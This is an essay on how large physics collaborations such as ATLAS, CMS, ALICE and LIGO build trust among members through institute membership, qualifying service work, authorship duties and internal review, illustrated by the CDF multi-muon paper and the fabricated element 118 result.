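# Membership, Authorship Duties and Reputation as Grounds of Trust in Research Collaborations, and Their Analogues for AI

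## Why members of a large collaboration must trust one another's work

A research collaboration is an organisation of universities and laboratories that build an experiment together, run it for years, and publish the results under shared rules. The largest are in particle physics. At CERN, the European particle-physics laboratory near Geneva, experiments had about ten people in the 1960s, and the largest now have more than 3,000 (Wells, 2024, *Large Collaborative international scientific endeavours and open science*). Nobody in a group that large can check everything that goes into a paper, so members accept most of it on the word of others.

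Several mechanisms support trust among members. Newcomers do shifts, calibration, software and other work that keeps the experiment running before they become authors. Signing a paper carries duties. Careless or dishonest members can lose their reputation, and the collaboration can penalise or even expel them. AI systems now do part of the research in some fields, and they have no career or legal liability, so it matters which of these mechanisms depend on either.

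### One result, from detector to paper

ATLAS is one of the two general-purpose detectors at the Large Hadron Collider, CERN's proton collider. The ATLAS Collaboration (2025) reported in *Evidence for the dimuon decay of the Higgs boson in pp collisions* that Higgs bosons sometimes appear to decay into two muons, heavier relatives of the electron. Theory predicts this for about one Higgs decay in 4,600. The physicists combined collisions from 2022 to 2024 with an older dataset and found an excess of muon pairs 3.4 standard deviations above what background processes alone would give.

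The excess is small compared with the background. In the mass range where the signal should lie, the 2022–2024 data contain about 475,000 events, and theory predicts that roughly 1,000 of them come from the Higgs boson. A slight error in the expected shape of the background could produce a false signal of this size or hide a real one.

The work behind the number starts with the trigger, the system that decides which collisions to record. For this analysis it required at least one energetic muon, and it caught about 91 per cent of the signal events that the later selection would have accepted. Someone also had to know exactly where the muon chambers stood, because an error in a chamber's assumed position distorts the measured curve of a muon's track and therefore the mass computed from it. The ATLAS Collaboration's *Outstanding achievements of ATLAS members celebrated at CERN* (2026) reports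 that in October 2026 ATLAS gave one of its awards for work outside physics analysis to seven people who had operated, calibrated and aligned the muon spectrometer during the running period that supplied the new data.

Other members simulated five billion ordinary muon-pair events and passed them through a software model of the whole detector. Others measured the luminosity, which determines how many collisions took place and so how many Higgs bosons to expect, or built the neural network that recognises sprays of particles from bottom quarks. The analysts cite separate publications for most of these inputs and carry the stated uncertainties into their own fit. They themselves sorted the events into 23 categories, mostly with machine-learning classifiers, and fitted signal and background curves to all 23 at once.

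Araque Espinosa, Baldi Levcovitz and colleagues (2020) describe the review that then follows in *A continuous integration and web framework in support of the ATLAS Publication*. An editorial board follows the analysis from an early stage and decides whether it merits publication. The draft goes out to the whole collaboration, the comments are discussed at a meeting, and the draft goes out a second time. It goes to a journal only after sign-off by the chair of the publication committee and then by the spokesperson, who is ultimately responsible for the scientific quality of ATLAS results.

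Few papers in any field get this much scrutiny before submission. But the reviewers examine the analysis and its documentation, and nobody realigns the chambers or remeasures the luminosity as part of the review. A member who reads the draft can question the fit or spot an odd number, but cannot check the three years of detector work behind the result.

Physicists then use finished results to produce new ones. The ATLAS Collaboration's *ATLAS completes its Run 2 portrait of the Higgs boson* summarises a later paper for which physicists combined 26 earlier measurements. They found that the overall rate of Higgs bosons was within about 1 per cent of the prediction, with an uncertainty of about 5 per cent. Each of the 26 measurements has a history like the one described above.

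### Institutes, team leaders and the spokesperson

ATLAS has over 6,000 active members, including students and engineers, and more than 2,500 of them are authors (*ATLAS Qualification Interface Refactoring Strategy*, 2025). They come from more than 170 institutions in 40 countries (ATLAS Collaboration, *The Collaboration*).

People belong to such an organisation through an institute. The CMS Collaboration, which runs the other general-purpose detector, describes itself as a consortium of academic institutions under a formal constitution. Funding agencies sign memoranda of understanding on the institutes' behalf. A full member institute pays towards running and upgrading the detector and provides people for shifts and other operational tasks. In return, its members can sign all the collaboration's papers. The amount it owes depends on how many authors with doctorates it has.

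Each institute in CMS has a team leader, who represents it and answers for its people. When a new institute applies, its team leader presents the group to the Collaboration Board, which discusses and votes on the application. The board is the highest decision-making body in CMS, and every institute with at least three paying physicists has an equal vote. In ATLAS, the corresponding board elects the spokesperson, who leads the collaboration for two years and may serve a second term.

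Wells adds that groups of institutes build particular parts of the apparatus, so the people who made a part tend to be the ones who know it in detail. Wells also notes that a physicist's home institute commits to supporting the physicist's activity. A spokesperson therefore leads thousands of people who mostly work for somebody else, and has little control over their salaries. The collaboration does control access to its data, its posts and its author list.

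### Epistemic dependence

John Hardwig's *Epistemic Dependence* (1985) gives the standard account of relying on work one has not checked. Hardwig considers a person B who has no evidence for a claim but has good reason to think that another person, A, does. B may be unable to repeat A's inquiry, judge its merits, or even understand it. Hardwig argues that B's belief in the claim can still be rational. Otherwise, we would have to call most beliefs in any complex society irrational and say that people become less rational the more their society knows.

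Epistemic dependence means having to accept a claim because someone else has the evidence or the skill to judge it. Hardwig's main example was a particle-physics paper with 99 authors that reported 47 events containing charmed particles. Building and improving the equipment had taken about 50 person-years, and collecting the data perhaps another 50. Five groups in different regions then divided the analysis, and one of them spent about 60 person-years on a third of the data. Hardwig wrote that many of the authors would not know how a given number in the article was obtained.

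Hardwig also described such knowledge as a chain, and the muon result fits this description well. One person knows the chambers' positions. A second knows the luminosity. A third takes the positions from the first and works out the momentum scale of the muons. A fourth takes the scale and the luminosity from colleagues and concludes that Higgs bosons decay to muons at a certain rate, and a fifth believes it because the fourth does. Hardwig leaves open who knows the rate. Either individuals can know things vicariously, without having the evidence, or only the community knows them. In *The Role of Trust in Knowledge* (1991), he concluded that the trustworthiness of a community's members is "the ultimate foundation for much of our knowledge". Most philosophers who work on the question accept some version of this, according to Koskinen's *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based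 science* (2023).

How deeply scientists depend on one another varies. Wagenknecht (2014), in *Opaque and Translucent Epistemic Dependence in Collaborative Scientific Practice*, calls the dependence opaque when a scientist lacks the expertise to do a colleague's part of the work or assess it thoroughly, and translucent when she has that expertise. In the translucent case, she usually does not check the work because she lacks the time. A physicist who once calibrated muon detectors could check the current calibration given a few free months, but a student who trains classifiers probably could not do the same for the trigger electronics. Wagenknecht argues that many cases fall in between. A scientist may be able to follow a colleague's explanation and question it closely without being able to do the work.

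The difference affects which safeguards can help. Where dependence is translucent, people stay careful simply because a colleague might check their work. Where it is opaque, a researcher can only ask another expert. Hardwig points out that this refines the dependence without ending it, since the researcher now relies on the second expert's opinion of the first.

He also observes that it matters little between equals whether someone is biased or dishonest, because the others can test the argument and will find out. A layperson can't test an expert's argument, so whether the expert is biased or dishonest is one of the few questions left to ask. Character matters in physics because members of a collaboration are experts in their own area and close to laypeople in most of the others.

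### Trust and reliance

Philosophers usually distinguish trust from reliance. Koskinen traces the common version of this distinction to Annette Baier, who held in 1986 that trust can be betrayed, whereas reliance can only be disappointed. Reliance is acting on the expectation that a person or thing will perform as needed, and trust is reliance on someone who can be held responsible. A climber relies on her rope, but the rope does not wrong her if it snaps. In *Science Without Trust*, Machery (2025) quotes a senior scientist whose postdoctoral fellow had invented his data, and who described the discovery as a betrayal. She had stopped looking at his original data once the first results looked exciting.

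Wilholt (2013) argues in *Epistemic Trust in Science* that relying on a colleague means trusting her to have the right attitude to the consequences of error, as well as to be honest and skilled. A researcher using any method can report something that is not there or miss something that is, and guarding against one mistake usually means accepting more of the other, or fewer definite results.

Researchers cannot choose a method by its overall reliability alone, because some errors are worse than others. Wilholt (2015), in *Collaborative Research, Scientific Communities, and the Social Diffusion of Trustworthiness*, gives an example. Suppose that 40,000 people in a population of 80 million carry HIV. A rapid test finds practically all of them but also gives about 240,000 healthy people a positive result, so it is right in 99.70 per cent of cases. A fake test that always comes out negative misses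 all 40,000 carriers but is right in 99.95 per cent of cases. Anyone who prefers the rapid test must therefore judge that a missed infection is worse than a false alarm.

Physicists make such judgements all the time, mostly in places where few readers look. In the muon analysis, the simulation poorly described jets close to the beam line, so the analysts added an uncertainty equal to five times the change in yield produced by a correction to the measured energies. The data did not determine the factor of five. A factor of two would have made the result look a little more precise, and ten would have been more cautious. Shared conventions limit how far such choices can vary, and Wilholt concludes that trusting a result always includes trusting the research community that set the conventions.

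Machery disputes that any of this requires trust. He defines trusting a colleague's report as assuming that she has good reasons for it, and relying on it as assuming only that she is able to have good reasons and is trying to. A baseball manager relies on his best hitter when he puts him in the line-up, knowing that he will miss more often than he hits. A lost hiker relies on a stranger's hesitant directions, and asks again when someone else comes along. Machery argues that scientists could rely on one another in this way, and that science would continue even if they discovered that they had trusted one another too much.

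The argument works best when a second source is available, as it was for the muon decay, where CMS had already seen an excess of 3.0 standard deviations with its own detector. Second sources are harder to find inside a collaboration, and an analyst who needs the alignment of the muon chambers will generally use the one the alignment team provides. The reliance Machery describes also requires more than reliance on a rope does. It is justified only by genuine signs of a colleague's competence and intentions, so a collaboration that followed his advice would still need ways of producing such signs.

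### What can justify trusting a colleague

One possible ground for trust is good character, meaning that the colleague is conscientious and would do the work properly even if nobody checked. Frost-Arnold (2013), in *Moral trust & scientific collaboration*, holds that confidence in colleagues' moral motives is a key part of what makes collaboration rational. Another ground is that the colleague has something to lose if the work turns out to be careless or dishonest, though it is disputed whether that is enough by itself. The remaining ground is procedure. If documentation, cross-checks and review would catch an error before it did harm, less depends on the person who might make it.

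Procedures are limited by the people who carry them out. Koskinen notes that even peer review works only if the reviewers are honest and thorough. Still, good procedures can make a group more trustworthy than its members. Wilholt argues that a group's trustworthiness does not reduce to that of its members, because much depends on how information moves among them and who may criticise whom. Six thousand honest people could therefore still publish many mistakes if their review system were poor.

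Each mechanism that collaborations use draws on a different mix of these grounds. Service work bears mainly on character, in a sense that includes competence. Colleagues see how a newcomer handles a dull task that others depend on, and they learn more from this than from a letter of recommendation. Service work also creates some stake, because someone who has put in the work could lose their place in the collaboration. Signing adds to the stake by tying a person's name to the result, although an author who is one of more than 2,500 may not feel very exposed. Signing also provides a small procedural check, since authors can read and object to drafts before publication.

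Reputation rests on past conduct, which is evidence of character, and members have a stake in keeping a good reputation. Sanctions, from a warning to expulsion, provide little more than a stake. They also depend heavily on procedure, because a penalty for inventing a calibration won't deter someone who is confident that no colleague will ever check the calibration.

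## Earning authorship through service work

Newcomers to a large collaboration usually have to do several months of service work, such as shifts or calibration, before they can sign its papers. The rules vary by experiment, and those of CMS, ATLAS, ALICE and LIGO cover most of the range. ALICE studies collisions of heavy nuclei at the Large Hadron Collider, and LIGO's members work with gravitational-wave detectors in the United States.

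### What an institute pays to join

Before anyone can qualify for authorship, the collaboration must admit their institute. ALICE (2024) charges a new member institute at least 50,000 Swiss francs on entry. As in CMS, the institute then owes yearly payments and service work in proportion to the number of its people with doctorates.

ATLAS also requires a payment on entry, though an institute can deliver some of it in kind, for example as software. According to ATLAS's *Join as an Institution*, the institute then pays about 10,000 francs a year for each author with a doctorate, including those still qualifying for authorship. It pays nothing for students, but ATLAS counts each student as 0.75 of a person when dividing up operation tasks. An institute with six authors who hold doctorates and four students would pay about 60,000 francs a year and owe the work of nine people. New institutes owe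 more than the normal share of work for their first two years.

A group also usually works with ATLAS for about a year before it applies to join, often as the guest of a member institute. Under ATLAS's *Collaboration membership*, ATLAS adds the guest's share of costs and tasks to the host's, and the two institutes agree how to meet it. The host therefore has good reason to find out whether its guests do what they promise. When the group applies for full membership, it needs a statement of support from the leader of the project it wants to work on, and the Collaboration Board then votes.

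The CMS constitution (2015) includes a standard letter to applicant institutes. In it, CMS asks whether the institute can bear its share of the calibration and shift work as well as the costs. It also wants a balance between what newcomers can realistically contribute and what the groups that spent years building the detector "can legitimately expect from you".

### From registration to signature right

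Once the institute is a member, its people can begin to qualify for authorship. CMS's *Authorship* currently requires a doctoral student or scientist to spend at least a year in the collaboration and complete six months of service, or four months if they registered after 1 July 2025. For physicists and engineers, the institute must also have paid the person's share of the operating costs.

When a newcomer has met these conditions, CMS grants the signature right automatically and notifies the team leader by email. The team leader can still withhold the right or remove it later. The team leader can also suspend the process at registration. The institute then owes no extra service for that person, but the one-year wait starts only when the team leader lifts the suspension. Any service the person does during the suspension still counts.

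The year of membership itself requires no work. It probably discourages people from joining just before a big result to get their names on it, and it gives colleagues time to get to know the newcomer.

In ALICE, physicists, postdocs and senior engineers wait a year before they can sign papers, and they must count towards their institute's share of the operating costs. Doctoral students wait six months, or not at all if they were already in ALICE as master's students. But each doctoral student must complete six months of service for the collaboration before submitting a thesis, and ALICE can suspend the signature rights of those who don't finish in time.

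A student in ALICE can therefore sign papers for a while before doing the service, whereas CMS requires the service first. ALICE sets no fixed amount of service for individual physicists and postdocs, who contribute to what their institute owes. Its team leaders also have less power than those in CMS, because they can remove a qualified author from the author list only with that person's consent.

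In ATLAS, newcomers do a single project called a qualification task. The teaching slides *Experimental HEP Analyses* (HEP is high-energy physics) describe it as service work that benefits the collaboration but does not lead to a publication, typically maintaining software or recalculating a calibration. Argonne National Laboratory's *Potential projects for ATLAS authorship qualification* lists software for checking jets, signal processing for one of the calorimeters, and design files for a new inner tracker. The leader of the relevant ATLAS project must approve the details.

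ATLAS (2017) told newcomers on its registration form that their team leader would choose the task and ask a technical supervisor to approve it. Newcomers had to go through this step to start qualifying and to see information about the physics analyses.

In *From internship to authorship*, Kretschmann (2023) describes how he qualified as an ATLAS author while a 19-year-old physics student at the University of Wuppertal. His qualification task was to improve the configuration of one of the programs that simulate collisions. An expert supervised the project, which had to last at least six months. Kretschmann sent in regular progress reports and finished by documenting the work and suggesting what others could do next. ATLAS had already made him an author of one paper because he had calculated cross-sections for it, but he had to complete the qualification task to sign the rest.

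These terms may have changed. *ATLAS Qualification Interface Refactoring Strategy* reports that ATLAS recently revised its qualification policy, and that its developers rewrote the software that tracks each member's progress to implement the new policy and adapt to later ones. The procedure is complicated enough that newcomers often need help with it. Members can ask a chatbot questions, and *chATLAS* (2026) lists booking shifts, getting credit for them and getting a qualification task approved among the most common subjects.

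### The LIGO formulas

The LIGO Scientific Collaboration (2024) sets out its conditions as formulas in its bylaws. It defines a full working week as 35 hours and calculates each member's work contribution as follows:

work contribution = research hours per week × fraction of them spent on LIGO ÷ 35

The research hours are an average over the year, and nobody can enter more than 35. People who belong to more than one LIGO group add up their contributions from each.

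An author must have a work contribution of at least 0.2 (seven hours a week) and devote at least half of their research effort to LIGO.

| Research hours per week | Share spent on LIGO | Hours on LIGO | Work contribution | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 60% | 8.4 | 0.24 | Qualifies |
| 14 | 40% | 5.6 | 0.16 | Fails both tests |
| 35 | 30% | 10.5 | 0.30 | Fails the half-effort test |

A lecturer with a heavy teaching load might have only 14 hours a week for research and still qualify by giving LIGO 8.4 of them. A full-time researcher who gives LIGO 10.5 hours does not qualify, because most of his research is elsewhere. The half-effort test therefore selects people whose main project is LIGO. The 0.2 minimum excludes people who do very little research, so someone with six research hours a week cannot qualify even by spending all of them on LIGO. Members whose contribution falls below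 0.2 because of medical or parental leave can ask the spokesperson for an exemption.

LIGO also has a waiting period for authorship. It revises the author list every February and August. Members who join before 15 June can appear on the list the following February, and those who join before 15 December can appear the following August, so newcomers wait between about eight and fourteen months.

Neither test requires service work, so seven hours a week spent analysing data for one's own paper count as much as seven hours of calibration. LIGO instead places the service duty on groups. The LIGO Scientific Collaboration (2023) expects each group to contribute a total of at least seven hours a week to infrastructure and operations for each member, excluding undergraduates, students who are not authors, administrative staff and emeritus members.

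Suppose a group has 16 members, including two undergraduates, two graduate students who are not yet authors, one administrator and one emeritus member. Then N is 10, and the group owes 70 hours a week, the equivalent of two people working full time. In exceptional circumstances the spokesperson can approve fewer hours. LIGO still marked this part of its policies as under development in August 2023, but the 2024 bylaws also require a minimum contribution from each group and refer to the policies for the amount.

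The lecturer in the table adds seven hours to her group's weekly service duty but has only 8.4 hours a week for LIGO. If she did those seven hours herself, she would have 1.4 hours left for her other LIGO work. Groups probably give much of this service to their full-time members instead.

### What the requirement does for trust

The simplest purpose of these rules is to share the work. ATLAS (2020) told a working group on how large collaborations recognise individuals that it regards all its members as equal shareholders in the data, because every publication depends on the work of so many of them. CMS has gone further in rewarding those who built the detector. Under its 2015 constitution, authors normally continue to sign papers for a year after leaving. Those who retire or leave particle physics get another four months for each year in which they were signing members before 2010, up to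 four years. A physicist who had signed for nine years before 2010 would get three extra years.

Sharing costs this way is fair, but members learn little about one another from it. The institute or its funding agency pays the fees, so a careless physicist at a paid-up institute meets the condition just as well as a careful one.

The duty also deters free-riders. In ALICE, all members have access to all the data, including data from shifts they did not take. If one of the roughly 170 institutes stopped doing its share of the service, it would keep all the time it saved for its own analyses but suffer less than 1 per cent of the harm to the experiment. Every other institute would have the same incentive to stop.

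ATLAS considered allowing short author lists on technical papers based on its internal simulations. The group that reviewed the idea in 2019 and 2020 advised against it. One of its concerns was that people would develop quick tools to get a publication and neglect slow, delicate calibration work.

An analyst has to be able to rely on somebody to align the muon chambers. Preventing free-riding makes it more likely that somebody will, but it gives no reason to believe that they will do it correctly.

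Training does more to build trust, at least in a person's skill. Kretschmann describes taking a two-day course on operating the ATLAS detector, then another course for the desk that monitors the inner detector. He also had to shadow experienced colleagues for a week before he could take his own shift in the control room. On his second shift, the collider produced its first stable collisions of lead ions in about five years, and he and the rest of the crew had to get the inner detector ready in time.

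Some collaborations also credit members for training others. sPHENIX (2023), which operates a detector at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York, counts mentoring junior members in calibration, software and similar tasks as qualifying service.

Training can also make colleagues' work less opaque to a newcomer, but only in the area it covers. A student does one task, chosen by the team leader, on an experiment with many subsystems.

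While newcomers are learning, their colleagues can also watch them work. The expert who supervised Kretschmann had at least six months to see whether he understood the program, met his commitments and reported problems. Other members then test the work by using it. If a student gets the momentum scale of the muons badly wrong, well-known particles will appear at the wrong mass, and somebody will soon ask why.

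This kind of observation is good evidence of skill and reasonable evidence of care, but weaker evidence of honesty, because newcomers know that an expert is watching and that their right to sign papers depends on the outcome. Dull work gives slightly better evidence of honesty, because a person on shift can approve a page of monitoring plots without looking at them and usually get away with it. Colleagues who see someone query an odd plot late at night learn something about how that person behaves when little seems to be at stake.

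Only the supervisor and a handful of colleagues see first-hand how well a newcomer worked. The other authors mostly learn only that he or she qualified, so they have to trust the supervisor's judgement as well as the newcomer's work.

The remaining function of service work is to deter people who are not committed from joining. Six months of service takes up a sixth of a three-year postdoctoral contract, and four months takes up a ninth. That is easy to justify for a physicist who expects to stay for ten years, but not for someone who just wants one famous paper on a CV. LIGO's half-effort test similarly excludes people who would like to be authors while working mostly on something else.

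A committed researcher is not necessarily honest, however. An ambitious researcher willing to invent data would expect the same career benefits from authorship as an honest one, and would be just as willing to spend six months earning it. Those months of work do give members more to lose later, but that matters only to those who think they might be caught.

### Who does the work, and how well

Training and observation only help with people who do service work, and many authors may do little of it. CMS bases the amount of service an institute owes on how many of its people are entitled to sign, and the team leader decides who does it. ATLAS and ALICE also assign operation tasks to institutes. The LIGO group that owes 70 hours a week could give all of them to two full-time specialists and leave its other eight counted members to analyse data.

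If a group has two specialists do its service work instead of ten people who each spend a day a week on it, the detector might well benefit, because the specialists will often do a better job. But their eight colleagues would get neither the training nor the scrutiny. A reader therefore cannot tell from a name on a LIGO paper whether that person has ever done any service.

CMS and ATLAS partly avoid this problem by requiring newcomers to do the initial work themselves. But this evidence gets old. According to *Experimental HEP Analyses*, ATLAS members who qualify stay on the author list until they leave, so a physicist could still be signing papers 15 years after the only service work that anyone watched closely.

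When an institute owes the work, its team leader has to answer for it. In LIGO, the principal investigator is ultimately responsible for what the group has promised. Each year the group reports on its progress, and a panel reviews the report before LIGO renews the group's agreement. Members of other groups thus have some reason to rely on the group's calibration even if they don't know who did it. They rely on the principal investigator to know which members are careful and to give those members the tasks that require care. That could work well in a group of ten, where everyone sees everyone else's work, and less well in a large one.

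Another weakness is that most of the conditions measure effort rather than quality. A LIGO member who spends seven hours a week on software has a work contribution of 0.2, however good or bad the software is. The groups also supply these figures themselves, by listing each member's planned effort on a roster. LIGO reviews what a group has achieved, but it relies on the group's account of how individual members divide their time. CMS grants the signature right automatically after enough months of service, so its stated conditions do not include a judgement of how good the work was.

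ATLAS comes closer to checking quality, since the newcomer has a supervisor, submits progress reports and writes documentation that others can use. But a supervisor who has spent months helping a student may be reluctant to reject mediocre work. It would be useful to know how many newcomers fail their qualification tasks. If almost nobody fails, qualifying shows that someone has put in the time and met a fairly low standard, though it shows more if supervisors regularly make people redo their work.

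CMS recently cut the service required of newcomers from six months to four, which also suggests that the requirement is mainly a way of dividing up work. The cut gives colleagues a third less time to observe each newcomer, which would be odd if the main aim were to test character. It makes more sense if CMS sets the amount according to how much work needs doing and how much it can reasonably expect from people on short contracts.

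Members also tend to hold service work in low regard. In its response to the working group on recognition, CMS wrote that people value technical work less than work closer to the physics, although no physics paper would be possible without technical work. CMS thought that the name "service work" itself showed this. It had set up a separate award for work on the detector, but merged it with its general achievement award because members saw the detector prize as second-tier. It also encourages the committee that chooses conference speakers to favour people who have done important service. CMS was unsure how well such measures work and said that finding out would require long-term studies.

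ATLAS has tried similar remedies. It gives awards for work outside physics analysis and keeps a database, open to all members, of what each person has contributed. In its response, ATLAS warned that physics analyses are easier to count than technical contributions, and that rewarding what is easy to count could divide physicists into two classes.

Low regard for service work affects trust in two ways. If newcomers see the work as something to get through before they can do physics, some of them will do it quickly and badly, and other people's results will depend on it. But because outsiders give little credit for service work, doing it well is better evidence of conscientiousness than it would be if it brought fame. Awards and conference talks should improve the work on average, but they also make it a little harder to tell who would have been careful without them.

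## What signing a paper commits a member to

In 2015 ATLAS and CMS published a joint measurement of the Higgs boson's mass with 5,154 authors. Habgood-Coote notes in *What's the Point of Authors?* that a significant number of them had died by then. Those who had died may well have deserved credit for years of work on the detectors, but they could not explain a number in the paper to a reader or correct it if it was wrong.

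Scientists use author lists both to credit people for their contributions and to show who is answerable for a result. Being answerable means being ready to explain the result, defend it, and withdraw it if it turns out to be false. Habgood-Coote compares publishing a paper to asserting something in conversation. People who make an assertion should believe it and know it to be true, and they must defend it or take it back when challenged. An engineer who builds a good magnet takes on none of these duties and deserves credit whatever the physicists later conclude.

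Credit and answerability can also conflict. In *Against Authorship*, written for the British Society for the Philosophy of Science, Habgood-Coote asks what should happen when someone contributes an important idea to a paper but disagrees with its conclusion. She must either sign and endorse a claim she rejects or lose the credit. Habgood-Coote would replace authors with contributors, writers, spokespersons and guarantors, and follows this scheme in *What's the Point of Authors?* itself. Its first page names about 40 contributors, but Habgood-Coote is the only writer, spokesperson and guarantor.

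### The medical editors' criteria

The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), whose recommendations many medical journals follow, requires authors to have earned credit and also to be answerable. An author must meet all four of these conditions:

1. She made a substantial contribution to the conception or design of the work, or to acquiring, analysing or interpreting the data.
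2. She drafted the paper or reviewed it critically for important intellectual content.
3. She approved the final version.
4. She agreed to be accountable for all aspects of the work, by ensuring that someone investigates and resolves any question about the accuracy or integrity of any part of it.

The fourth condition requires an author to make sure that questions about the paper get answered, though she need not be able to defend every part of it herself. The ICMJE also expects her to know which co-authors are responsible for which other parts, and to have confidence in their integrity.

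Suppose a physicist with signature right spends the year calibrating one part of a detector and never opens the draft of a certain paper. She probably meets the first condition if her calibration went into the data, but not if the data are older than her membership. She fails the second because she did not work on the text. She meets the third only if failing to object counts as approval. As for the fourth, she qualified through membership and service, and never agreed to anything about this particular paper.

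Another member of the same collaboration might read the draft closely, send comments and meet all four conditions. Readers cannot tell from the author list which member is which.

### What particle physicists proposed

The particle physics commission of the International Union of Pure and Applied Physics (IUPAP) had been worried for some time about authorship in large collaborations. Aihara, Foa and colleagues (2005), in *Report by the Working Group on Authorship in Large Scientific Collaborations*, described the practice at the time as "an entitlement to authorship, based on membership". They noted that long author lists include many people who know little about the published material, and that readers cannot tell whom to ask about it. BaBar and Belle, two big experiments of the time, each produced about a hundred journal and conference papers a year, and few if any of their authors had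 read and understood them all.

Aihara and colleagues also saw advantages in the practice. It reflects the whole collaboration's responsibility for the result, and gives people who run the detector the same credit as those who analyse the data. It also avoids arguments over which of several hundred colleagues deserve to be authors.

At Belle, an experiment in Japan with almost 300 scientists, eligible members had to choose one of three statements on a web page before each paper came out. They could say that they had read the paper and agreed with it, that they had read it and disagreed, or that they had not contributed enough. Only those who chose the first became authors.

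Within four years, fewer than half of the eligible members were signing a typical paper. Of 271 people, 125 had signed more than three quarters of the latest 30 papers, and 44 had signed fewer than a quarter. Aihara and colleagues found no evidence that funders or universities had cut support for people with shorter publication lists.

The Belle system relies on members to be honest about what they have read, but it gives a signature a definite meaning, so anyone who signs without reading the paper has made a false statement. Aihara and colleagues doubted that the system would shorten the author lists of ATLAS or CMS enough to make individual contributions visible. That is a problem for assigning credit, but having all 1,000 authors read a paper would still make them much more answerable for it.

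Three years later, IUPAP's *Assessment of Individual Achievements in Large Collaborations in Particle Physics* (2008) made seven proposals:

- Each collaboration should have clear, public rules on who can be an author.
- It might publish a web page for each paper, showing who contributed to the analysis, calibration, operation and so on.
- Physicists' lists of their "most relevant publications" should follow common criteria, such as being named on that web page as a significant contributor.
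- Small groups should publish signed notes on their technical work.
- Collaborations should keep a public record of each member's notes, talks, posts and work on running the experiment.
- They could consider marking some names as main authors.
- They should make more use of awards.

These proposals are mostly about credit, and would help a hiring committee more than a critic of the result. IUPAP said it wanted to make individual achievements more visible without harming the collaborative spirit. The web page would do the most to make members answerable for their work, because a reader with doubts about the calibration could find out who did it. But IUPAP did not propose that authors confirm they have read the paper, even though a member of Belle sat on the working group.

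IUPAP's guideline reserves authorship for people who played a significant part in a study's "concept, design, execution and interpretation". Taken literally, this requires an author to contribute to all four, which would rule out most members of any large collaboration. The "and" was probably a slip, since IUPAP cited the American Physical Society (APS) as an example, and the APS guidelines that Aihara and colleagues quote have "or" instead.

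### A draft's path through ALICE

ALICE reviews drafts much as ATLAS does, and its constitution details the steps. The analysts first write an internal note with all the information needed to reproduce their result, while a small committee follows their work. They then present the result at a meeting open to every member. If the Physics Board approves it for publication, a paper committee writes the draft.

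The Editorial Board next appoints an internal review committee that includes experts and non-experts on the topic. The reviewers examine the analysis, its documentation and the text, and recommend changes. Once they approve the draft, the Editorial Board checks it and sends it to the whole collaboration.

Members have ten working days to comment, or fifteen if the board extends the period, and they can see all the supporting material. The board also asks up to five institutes for detailed comments. ALICE expects members to raise any serious remaining problems in this round.

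The paper committee then revises the draft and answers the comments. The reviewers check it again, and members get at least five more working days, mainly to see whether the committee has dealt with their points. The Editorial Board makes a final review, obtains CERN's approval and submits the paper to a journal. The spokesperson settles any disputes during this process. In exceptional circumstances, the Management Board can approve a faster procedure for a paper.

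Any author can remove their own name from a paper. ALICE's authorship rules do not require those who keep their names on to confirm that they have read it. A name on an ALICE paper therefore normally shows that the member qualified for authorship, had at least 15 working days to look at the draft, and did not withdraw.

Readers can still learn something from the fact that so many people raised no objection. Suppose a draft containing an error goes to 1,000 authors, each with an independent 1 per cent chance of noticing and reporting it. The chance that all of them miss it is 0.99<sup>1000</sup>, or about 1 in 23,000. If each has only a 0.1 per cent chance, the error gets through about 37 per cent of the time. The true chances are not independent, because people are less likely to read a draft carefully when they expect others to do so. That may be why the board assigns a few institutes to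 comment.

The calculation also assumes that the error is visible in the draft or its supporting documents. If someone has misaligned a detector or altered the data, most authors have almost no chance of noticing, so another thousand signatures would add very little assurance.

### The CDF multi-muon paper

Members rarely use their right to withdraw. Aihara and colleagues reported that collaborations discourage withdrawal and try hard to make the analysts answer every criticism. The best-known exception comes from CDF, one of two large experiments at the Tevatron collider near Chicago.

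In October 2008 CDF posted a 70-page paper on collisions that had produced puzzling muons. In about 300,000 events, at least one muon seemed to originate outside the beam pipe, more than 1.5 centimetres from the beam. About 70,000 of these events contained more muons than expected. Neither known physics nor known quirks of the detector could account for them. A new process would have been the biggest discovery in particle physics for decades.

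Almost a third of CDF's roughly 600 members, including all the members from some universities, left their names off the paper, according to Physics World's *Fermilab ‘ghosts’ hint at new particles* (2008).

Many of them thought that CDF should do more checks before publishing. Mark Lancaster of University College London found the effect very interesting and statistically significant, but withdrew his name because the analysis was still "a work in progress". The Oxford group didn't sign either. Its member Peter Renton explained that others in CDF were still studying whether ordinary processes could produce such events, and that the group wanted them to finish before anyone drew conclusions. Jacobo Konigsberg, one of CDF's two spokespersons, thought it natural that some members would be uncomfortable signing a technical paper whose results nobody could fully explain.

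These people declined to vouch for the result, but none of them said that the data were false. Many of them presumably had a claim to credit for helping to run the detector, so they evidently thought signing meant more than being a member in good standing.

The other 400 or so signatures are harder to interpret. Some members must have read the paper and judged it ready. The analysis leader, Paolo Giromini, certainly did, and he told Physics World that his team had done every check they could think of. Others may not have given it much thought. But CDF had shown its members the analysis in July, so they had about three months to form a view, and a public row among colleagues makes people more likely to read a draft. Leaving one's name on this paper was therefore probably better evidence of agreement than leaving it on a routine one.

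CDF's internal reviewers made the authors remove some of their wording about possible interpretations, and the paper did not claim a discovery. Within days, Giromini and six others posted a separate paper under their own names, suggesting that three new particles could explain the events. Nobody has since confirmed that these particles exist.

The original paper was also hard for outsiders to check. Tommaso Dorigo, a member of CDF, wrote on Science 2.0 that eminent theorists had read it several times and still got the implied rate of new physics wrong by a factor of three. CDF later returned to the question with more data and, in his view, a much clearer analysis.

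### Element 118

The 15 people who signed a 1999 paper from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory were more trusting. They had fired krypton nuclei at a lead target and reported making three atoms of element 118, each identified by the chain of alpha particles it emitted as it decayed. Victor Ninov, the first author, had analysed the data and told the others about the chains.

Laboratories in Germany, Japan and France could not reproduce the result, and neither could the Berkeley team in 2000. During another run in 2001, Ninov announced a new chain, but colleagues who searched the same data with their own programs could not find it. They then searched the original data for the 1999 chains and could not find those either. The laboratory withdrew the claim in July 2001. LBNL's committee of inquiry (2002) concluded that Ninov had fabricated the chains, which he denied.

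Other members of the team said that only Ninov knew how to use the analysis program in 1999. The committee did not accept this as an excuse, because "it took no special expertise to go back and check the raw data". Any of several co-authors could have searched the files for a decay at the reported time. In Wagenknecht's terms, they treated their translucent dependence on Ninov as if it were opaque.

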